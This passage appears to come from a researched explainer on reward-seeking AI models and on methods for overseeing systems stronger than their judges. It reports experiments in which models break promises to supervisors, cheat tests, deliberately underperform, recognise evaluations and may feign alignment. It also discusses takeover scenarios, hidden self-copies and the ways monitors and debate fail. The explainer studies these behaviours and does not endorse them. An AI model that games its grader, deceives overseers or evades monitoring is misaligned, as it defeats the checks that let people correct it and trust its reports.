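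Cohen is more pessimistic about this kind of oversight. In the Hear This Idea interview, he imagines a very advanced agent telling its weaker overseers that it will create a helper to take over the world and give them all maximum reward forever. The overseers wouldn't have to devise the plan or do any work, so he sees no reason for them to refuse.

### Could people give the system what it wants?

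Developers can make the second premise less likely to hold by nearly guaranteeing the system full reward. Redwood Research argues that if a system has a desire that takes few resources to satisfy, satisfying it leaves the system with less to gain from disempowering its developers. It also gives the system something to lose, because the developers stop satisfying the desire if they catch it acting dangerously. In the made-up example, raising the guaranteed reward from 0.8 to 0.99 means a 90% chance of success is no longer enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

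This seems to conflict with Cotra's point that training needs unequal rewards. Developers could avoid the conflict by training the system normally and satisfying its desire for reward only once it is in use. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing for this by giving the model a fairly safe desire for high scores before reinforcement learning begins. If the model then cheats, training may strengthen that desire instead of a more dangerous one, and developers can satisfy the safer desire later.

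Redwood Research mainly has in mind a system that mostly wants to help and can't yet take over, but does sloppy safety research because it is trying to score well. Once it has its score, it may concentrate on the research. But a system that cares only about the score might stop trying. Mallen also warns that satisfying one desire could make others more influential, including a small desire for long-term power.

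The system also has to believe the promise. If people offer 0.99 but the system thinks there is a 10% chance that they will give it nothing, the offer is worth only about 0.89. Mallen finds it hard to imagine a system with long-term concerns trusting people to respect its interests after they have built far more powerful AI. A person or another AI trying to seize power could also promise the system reward in return for help, and keeping that promise after a successful takeover would take very few resources.

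Even if the system fully believes a promise of payment, the promise only raises the chance of success it would need before trying to take control of its reward. Mallen therefore sees payment as a way to extend the period in which such systems cooperate, and doesn't expect it to work at every level of ability. An agent like Cohen's, which plans over a million years, would still have a great deal to gain from taking control even if it were guaranteed a reward of 0.99.

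### Would people notice in time?

The fourth premise is that people will fall further behind until an attempt to take control is likely to work. Mallen expects the first reward-seekers to reveal themselves earlier, because a system that cares only about the current episode can't wait for a better opportunity. It may make a crude attempt to seize control of its score even if people are sure to find out the next day. Current systems already show less dramatic signs, such as the unfinished work that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described. Cohen's agent would give no such warning, because its long-term plans would take into account that people would shut it down if they noticed anything.

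Noticing the problem helps only if people respond well. Mallen describes developers choosing between deploying a system they know is misaligned, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors. More training may produce a system that aims to stay deployed and hides whatever might get it replaced. Taking over would serve that aim, since nobody could remove a system that had complete power. But Mallen also thinks clear early evidence might persuade companies to pause or pay for slower, safer methods.

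The first serious step might be much smaller than a takeover. Mallen worries that a system might secretly start a copy of itself on the company's computers, perhaps just to look around without being monitored. People could correct the copy if they found it, so it would have a reason to keep hiding and would be free to plan how to do so. However, an unmonitored reward-seeking copy would probably conclude that nobody will score it, so it is unclear why it would help the system that started it.

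Mallen doubts that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate a system to take over the world. He still thinks any fitness-seeker that could easily take over would be at high risk of trying, because control would be more reliable than depending on unpredictable people. He is less sure that systems this capable would still be fitness-seekers. By then, AI labour might be so plentiful that developers could shape a new system's thinking directly, instead of rewarding its behaviour and hoping for the right motives.

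## What do experiments show about how present systems treat reward?

Current models cheat on coding tasks often enough that evaluators track it. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In its early submissions, the model hid code that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing them.

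A model that cheats in this way is not necessarily after reward, because a habit can produce the same cheating. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to label difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. The trick raises its score, but the model may use it without ever considering how its work will be scored. A model that does seek reward may never cheat if honest work scores well.

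One way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one with a fixed habit is to change what the model believes about its grader. If a model that skips tests comes to believe that skipped tests count as failures, it should stop skipping them if it seeks reward and continue if it is following a habit.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

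The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts, that describe what a grader rewards as though it were fact. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. The researchers avoided putting the information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

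Teaching a model about only one party's wishes gave misleading results. In one early trial, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favours a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal was to help its user might adopt the grader's style after inferring that the user would like it too.

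They therefore trained two copies of each model and put the grader in conflict with a rival authority. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and the rival prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, it is the other way round. The difference in behaviour is the grader gap:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

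f is a feature such as list comprehensions, R is the share of programs that have it, G is the grader and D is the rival. If 70% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the rival would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

Percentages make features hard to compare, because the rate of a feature that already appears in 90% of programs can rise by only ten percentage points. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 30% to 70% and a rise from 90% to 98% are both increases of about 1.69.

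The experiment used three coding features with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when they occur. The alternatives to the grader were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law. The law served as a control, since a model has little reason to take it into account while coding.

### What changed during o3's training

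The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

On average, the grader gap grew from the earliest version to the latest against all three rivals. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority in their documents. The growth varied a lot by task, though. It was clear on short Python exercises, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% chance that the gap between grader and users had grown.

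Choosing quotation marks to please a grader does little harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands that the task be finished by any means. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool.

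| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, the late version recalled that the leadership wanted honesty but reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. It planned to make the promise and break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then carried out the plan without telling the user.

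The late version had broken its promise at close to this 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The model could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Both sets of documents also discuss honesty at length, which may be why both made the early version break its promise less often than before.

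A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version but a large effect on the late one.

### Does the gap really measure reward-seeking?

Because o3's inclinations are unknown, Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose inclinations they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on the other three kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

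The researchers think this model had not learned its new preference very well. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training did move it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means changes in the gap are easier to interpret than the gap's size in any one model.

As an independent check, Redwood Research provided two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points before the training to 15 after, and Redwood had noticed that its Kimi model learned to cheat less strongly. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so learning to edit tests had apparently made both models more willing to follow a grader, even on a choice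 as trivial as how to build a list.

Better recall might explain why the gap grew in o3, because later versions mention the invented facts more often in their reasoning. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the facts correctly, but this left very little data. On ten of the 14 kinds of task, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers. Longer reasoning did not explain the growth, and the gap also grew when measured in plain percentages.

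In its reasoning on the four kinds of task the researchers checked, the model hardly ever mentioned any authority except the grader. The gap may therefore arise as much from the model not thinking of its developers' wishes while coding as from it favouring the grader's wishes when it considers both. If so, reminding the model what its developers want might help a lot. The researchers suggest testing conflicts between the grader and Python's official style guide, which a programmer would naturally think about, but they have not tried this.

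The researchers also tried a simpler version of the experiment that states the conflicting wishes in the prompt, and it did not show the rise. Both the early and late versions of o3 tended to favour the grader's wishes, but the late version generally did so no more than the early one, and often less. The researchers attribute this mainly to the late version's tendency to reason at length about what the test was for. They also found that it was worse at following instructions in general.

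Results from prompts can be fragile. For GPT-5.5, a newer model with safety training, adding one odd label to the prompt turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. But Højmark and colleagues revised the documents and training extensively to make the document method reliable, and they trusted it partly because it then gave the result they expected. A replication by another group would be valuable.

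Training on documents can also have side effects. The researchers drew conclusions about the original o3 from tests of altered copies, without broadly comparing the two on unrelated tasks. In a separate trial, Apollo researchers used documents to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a benchmark would make it lose knowledge. The model sometimes concluded that it had already lost the knowledge, and deliberately did badly because it thought it wasn't smart enough to do well.

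Each coding-style result also comes from a single round of document training. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most six points, although any two sets of documents shared more than 80% of their contents. The bigger limitation is that the rise comes from one training run and the tasks were mostly short, so the experiment gives little evidence about how an agent would behave during weeks of research.

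### What models write about their graders

Another way to look for reward-seeking is to read what models write before they answer. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also worked on the grader-gap paper, did this in a March 2026 essay for OpenAI. In tabletop games, "metagaming" means using knowledge that a player's character could not have. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the situation in the prompt, such as when a model filling in an airline's safety report starts to wonder how someone will score its answer.

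Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can work out what a grader wants and then ignore it. But a model that often reasons this way is at least able to seek reward deliberately.

During o3's capability training, metagaming increased on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 had not trained on such tasks. No samples from the engineering tasks contained this remark. In one test, the model metagamed more while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase.

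In one test, incentives affected how much the model talked about being evaluated. When the researchers told it that a high score on a quiz would stop its deployment, later versions talked about evaluation much more. There was no such increase when they told it that a low score would stop its deployment.

The model also began using odd words for whatever was judging it, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this. A monitor that searched only for words like "grader" would have missed much of the reasoning.

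OpenAI gave o3 alignment training before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late capability-trained version with the released model and found very different effects in three tests.

| Test | Samples with metagaming, before and after | Samples with misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Records that exceed a required limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
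| A quiz in which a high score stops deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the test with the records, the model almost stopped falsifying them, but the researchers can't yet tell whether it learned to be honest for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. In the quiz, both metagaming and deliberate underperformance became more common after alignment training.

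Metagaming seems to be rare in live use. OpenAI confirmed it in about one in 10,000 conversations in a sample of internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and in about three per 10,000 replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, and the counts leave out reasoning that the automatic monitor missed or the model did not write down. Even so, the rates are so far below those in the tests that models probably reason this way mainly when a situation looks like a test or a training task.

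### A stray note about grading

In the toy test of o3 mentioned earlier, a stray note about grading contradicts the user's instruction, and the model's answer is a single number that shows which one it followed. In a similar test in the grader-gap paper, the user asked for a random odd number, but the note indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and a late version of o3 answered 4.

The late version followed the note more often than the early version or the released o3 did, across different wordings of the instructions. The note's strangeness may have prompted some of this behaviour, but the other two versions saw the same note and followed it less. When the researchers wrote the note in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the late version deciphered it in its reasoning and then followed it.

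The researchers told the model in increasingly emphatic terms that they did not want it to use the hint, but the late version still sometimes did. They then threatened to audit a certain share of cases. The model used the hint somewhat less often when audits were more likely, but it sometimes used it even when an audit was almost certain.

This is odd behaviour for a model that carefully calculates its reward. Suppose following the note brings a reward of 1 without an audit and 0 with one, while following the instruction always brings 0.2. If the chance of an audit is 99%, following the note has an expected reward of only 0.01, so a reward maximiser that believed the threat would follow the instruction.

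The late version may not have believed the threat, just as it often dismissed the warning that a person would read its reasoning. It might also have had a strong habit of obeying anything that looked like a grader, and justified its actions afterwards. Both explanations fit the results and suggest that the threat of an audit is a weak safeguard for a model in this state.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

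Reward hacking may teach a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to cheat in coding environments the company had used for real training. The researchers first taught the models about possible cheats, then rewarded them for passing the tests. Once the models were cheating, they also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned.

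Højmark and colleagues interpret results like these as a sign that models come to treat winning the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. If so, the harm comes less from the cheat itself than from repeatedly rewarding a model for something it understands to be unwanted. This would also explain why it helps to tell models during training that the cheats are acceptable.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on the late version of o3 but found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The model also never adopted a villainous persona, as some other models have after training on bad behaviour. When it did misbehave in their own tests, they could not tell why from its reasoning.

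The reason for the difference is unclear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention that successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout this part of o3's training, though they do not say this caused the difference. It is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic's models repeatedly received reward for cheating. But Anthropic had also taught its models about the cheats beforehand, and the o3 researchers ran only some of the tests.

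If this guess is right, a model can become more attentive to its grader while rarely cheating successfully, because working out what the tests check and then doing good work is usually an effective way to earn reward. A developer that watched only for successful cheating during training could therefore miss a growing tendency to prioritise satisfying the grader.

### Signs in newer models

Developers now look for reasoning about graders in newer models and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on unspoken awareness of graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card also describes a case in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

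For Claude Opus 4.8, released a month later, Anthropic used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports a test of whether this awareness affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness of a grader, the model's reward fell. But the effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The researchers saw no severe increase in misbehaviour.

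A blog summary by Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, gives figures from the same card. In the coding environments most open to cheating, about 24% of training episodes showed unspoken awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model exploited it. The figure for live use was about 3%.

This suggests, reassuringly, that these models' ordinary behaviour depends little on thinking about graders. It does not show what they would do if they believed the grader rewarded dishonesty, a situation in which the late version of o3 did badly. Nobody seems to have published a grader gap for a Claude model.

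OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about the grader in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. For example, a model that guesses it is in a safety test but behaves as it otherwise would is only metagaming. If it behaves better because of the guess, the test no longer shows how it would behave in ordinary use.

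OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted an illegitimate shortcut in the software that ran some difficult hacking problems. Sol tried to use it most of the time, and Astra never did. But in about half of those runs, Astra wrote about how its work would be graded, so it may have recognised the trap.

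OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports concerns that the model might be pretending to behave well to pass the tests. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. A fall in written metagaming would therefore be weak evidence that a model had stopped thinking about its graders.

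The grader gap does not require a model to write down its reasoning, but the model must believe the documents. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt and found only one in which a model considered that the implanted facts might be fake. They are unsure that the method will keep working on more capable models, which may be better at noticing facts that conflict with what they already know.

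### Three readings of the evidence

Turner believed that models which cheat on tests are not seeking reward for its own sake. As evidence, he cited an earlier experiment in which Claude could edit its own reward function but did so in well under 1% of trials. But he noted that there was no experimental data on the subtler possibility that a model chooses actions because they score well but never tampers with the score.

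The grader-gap experiments provide some of that data. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it held one belief about the grader and 9% of the time when it held another, which a habit of finding loopholes would not explain. But the results don't show that the model cared about a number on a server. After so much training on coding tasks, it may have treated whatever the grader checks as part of the task, and Turner could fairly say that this is still different from wanting reward for its own sake.

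Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models understand their situation better. Like Carlsmith, they think it will be hard to train away. They may be right, but their evidence of growth comes from versions of o3 without safety training. The released o3 was less likely to follow the stray note, so later training can at least weaken or hide the tendency.

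None of these experiments shows why a model wants to please its grader. A model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer would both have a large grader gap. Schoen says that people who first saw the late version's reasoning often assumed the model cared only about reward on the current episode, and so found the results less worrying. He thinks nobody can yet tell whether that assumption is right.

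He argues that "go for the reward" works so well in capability training that a schemer could come to rely on it as a rule of thumb and would seldom need to think about its distant goal. Honest tests might in principle separate the two kinds of model, but almost any question that touched on reward led the late version to reason at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. Schoen does not believe that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term plan, because it was not capable enough at long tasks.

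Apollo researchers have suggested a more direct experiment. They would teach one copy of a model that graders have power over whether it can achieve its long-term goal, and teach another copy that graders have no such power. A model that values approval for its own sake should try to please the grader in both cases, while a schemer should try only when it believes the grader has power over its goal. However, the researchers would first have to guess the model's long-term goal.

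## What could keep feedback and oversight sound when people understand less?

Developers can improve the grading without knowing why a model tries to please its grader. Some of the remedies researchers have proposed help a judge reach the right verdict on work that is too long or too hard to check. Comprehension audits test whether people still understand what they approve. Another method makes an agent more cautious in live use when its overseers are worried. Other proposals change which behaviour training rewards, or what a model learns when the reward is wrong.

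### Debate over a claim too long to check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge.

Suppose a model gives £5 million as the total of the payments in a 1,024-page ledger, and the judge has time to add up only one page. A second model disputes this total. In the first round, the first model has to give a total for each half of the ledger, and the two totals have to add up to £5 million. If the real sum is different, at least one of these totals must be wrong. The second model picks a half whose total is wrong, and the judge ignores the other half. The first model then has to split the disputed 512 pages in the same way. After ten rounds only one page is in dispute, and the judge adds it up. A ledger twice as long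 would need only one more round.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in theory, a judge can use ideal debaters to settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long to repeat.

However, one debater has to be truthful. If both models want the judge to believe the false total, neither will object to it. The truthful debater also has to be able to find the mistake, which is easy in a ledger but may not be in a long scientific argument. A model might know that the conclusion is false without being able to tell which of several hundred steps fails, and a dishonest opponent can write the argument to make the faulty step as hard as possible to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

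Experiments have compared debate with a single AI adviser that answers the judge's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that judges were more accurate with debate when the experimenters made the single adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. This condition puts the adviser at a disadvantage, because a model that chose its own answers might be right much more often.

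### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be before oversight fails. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)),

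so an overseer rated 400 points lower at a game wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then worked out how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, which they took from a website where people compare chatbots. The table gives their estimates for an opponent whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
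| Debate | Pick the correct one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimate therefore suggests that, at this gap, debate gives the judge almost no useful information.

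The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The chance of failure also grows with repetition. A company that had to pass such a test every month, with a 99% chance each time, would have about an even chance of failing at least once within 69 months.

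These figures are extrapolated from simple games in which models were prompted to play a villain, so they are poor estimates of the chance of controlling a real system. Some details are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the code game, more capable models won more often because their hidden faults were more likely to work, but working faults were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

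### Questioning a model that cannot remember the last question

A developer can restore an AI model to an earlier saved state, so that it no longer remembers the previous question. Guan and colleagues use this to check a single model without assuming that anyone is truthful.

In one of their examples, a model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and says which laws the company has broken. Suppose its verdict on one law depends on 10,000 small judgements that a person could easily make one at a time, such as whether an email mentions a payment. The model first makes all 10,000 judgements. One part of the protocol checks that the verdict follows from them, without repeating the whole calculation. A person then asks the model for some of the judgements, chosen at random, and checks them. After each question, the developer rewinds the model to the point just after it made the judgements,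 so it can't adjust an answer to fit earlier questions.

This works only if the verdict is robust, meaning that it changes only if more than a certain share of the small answers change. A false verdict then needs at least that share of false answers. If the share is 5%, the probability that 100 random checks miss them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The number of checks would be the same for 10 million judgements as for 10,000.

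In a test, a simple classifier of handwritten digits replaced the human judge. The largest calculation used about 67 million of the classifier's judgements, but across all the sizes tested the checker typically needed only about 76. The protocol had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. It saved the checker time only when a calculation used more than about seven million judgements. At the largest size, checking took an eighth as long as doing the calculation directly.

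Unlike the proof systems that blockchains use, the protocol does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is putting such assumptions under more scrutiny, citing the recent AI results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an example.

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything that survives the rewind, such as a note in a shared file. Many working agents have this kind of memory, so a developer would have to remove it during questioning. The protocol also can't help with a claim that depends on a single detail. The claim "This program has no backdoor" can be false because of one line in a million, and a random check of 100 lines would miss that line 99.99% of the time.

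It also treats the person's small judgements as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues analyse what happens when the person makes mistakes. In their version, the person accepts a claim once it passes a set number of checks and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and the person wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks. With five checks, the person accepts about 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones. With 20 checks, the person accepts almost no false claims but rejects about a third of the true ones.

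Small checks can beat one large check if they are easy enough to do reliably, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In earlier experiments by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the judges' verdicts varied so much that the combined result was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues used AI models in place of people, so their tests can't show how reliable people would be.

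### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the judge will often be wrong and tries to get good behaviour out of the model anyway. In experiments, a small AI model stands in for people and labels examples for a larger one. Researchers then measure how much of the performance gap the larger model recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score)/(best score − teacher's score).

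The best score is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the best score is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student can outscore its teacher because it already has a lot of knowledge about the subject, and the labels may serve mainly to specify the task.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

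The problem is further from being solved than that figure suggests. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and a server scored each one against the correct labels, which nobody has when people can't judge the work. Some agents also found ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

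Tests on other tasks and models are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, while their second-best made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method learns when to use the teacher's label and when to use the student's judgement. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models but raised Sonnet's score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting Sonnet's judgement was too crude.

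Simpler improvements have had modest effects. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes giving more weight to labels that the weak teacher is confident about. On questions from four online forums, this raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 55.8% to 56.6%. For the larger of the two student models, it lowered the win rate on two of the forums.

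Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The Sonnet trial used production equipment, but it was an experiment with no clear benefit. Companies do use AI to check AI in less structured ways. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first copy of GPT-6 Astra produced. Asking a second copy is much simpler than a debate and offers little protection against mistakes that both copies make.

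### Examining the people who approve the work

Better judging tools don't ensure that anyone at the company understands what it is building. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test that understanding directly in something like a doctoral oral exam.

Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a model is trained. They then question the people who directed the work and accepted the result, however much of the work AI did. Between them, these people have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions, and have a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the industry can.

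The meeting comes at short notice, so that staff can't cram, and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. They have to show that they understood the work when they approved it.

If they fail, the company must stop developing that piece of work and pause the release of any system that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their group loses permission to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals are not punished, so they have less reason to bluff.

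Auditors would examine only a random sample of the work. If staff don't understand a share f of it, n audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one piece of work they don't understand. For a 99% chance, auditors need 17 audits if f is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Samples of this size are enough to reveal a general problem at a company, but would probably miss a single badly understood change.

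Audits would also take a lot of people's time. If five people attend each 90-minute meeting, 90 audits take 675 person-hours, and the auditors, who must be experts with months of access to the company's code and records, need much longer to prepare. Bodkin and colleagues consider the overhead modest, and for a large company the meetings probably would be. The greater burden is that staff would have to spend time understanding AI's work before approving it, and might approve much less of it. The audits are meant to have this effect, but a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to weaken them. Bodkin and colleagues think rules that bind every laboratory would be the best protection against this.

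Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading laboratory. They also test a team's understanding rather than the correctness of its work, so a team could explain its design well and still have missed a dangerous line of code.

### Choosing a cautious action when overseers are worried

In live use, an agent must act before anyone has settled whether its plan is good. The calibrated method from Overman and Bayati, described earlier, penalises an action when weaker overseers score it very differently from a safe default, and adjusts the penalty after each result.

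In the main test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three repairs for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, a prompt told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough repair. The default was a quick repair with no planted flaw. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each repair in ten separate calls, seeing only that repair and four random project files each time.

| Rule for choosing a repair | Chosen repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
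|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty adjusted to a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty adjusted to a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker overseers kept the rate of flaws near the target, but with a 5% target the company would solve only a few more problems than if it always chose the default. Results were similar in text adventure games, where a 10% target for avoidable ethical violations led to a rate of 10.9%.

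The guarantee puts a ceiling on the total number of harmful actions. After n actions there can be at most

αn + (λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1

of them. As before, α is the target rate and η sets the size of each adjustment. λ_start is the initial level of caution, and λ_safe is the level at which the agent always chooses the default. With made-up values of 0 for λ_start, 3 for λ_safe and 0.3 for η, the agent can exceed its target by at most 11 harmful actions, however long it runs.

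For this to hold, the default must be harmless in every situation. An agent that runs a hospital's power supply may have no harmless default, since doing nothing could be the worst choice. The overseers' scores must also differ at least slightly between the default and every other action the agent proposes. If they give a harmful action the same score as the default, the penalty is zero and no amount of caution will prevent the action.

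Overman and Bayati prove that their guarantee still holds when reports of harm arrive late, but a delay of up to D actions raises the ceiling by D. In the made-up service that takes a million actions a day, a 60-day delay would raise the ceiling by 60 million, which would make the guarantee worthless. They also warn that the method suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare catastrophes, because the agent becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

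### Rewarding a step before anyone knows the result

Because an action normally gets credit for rewards that arrive later in the episode, a model can learn to do something early on that makes a later check easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Each action is reinforced only by

immediate reward + judge's approval,

where the approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the judge. Standing on a ladder forever would earn nothing, because it doesn't improve anything.

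In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then a poor program that passed them. With step approval, it scored lower in training, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities, and used the tone to decide. With step approval, nationality had no effect.

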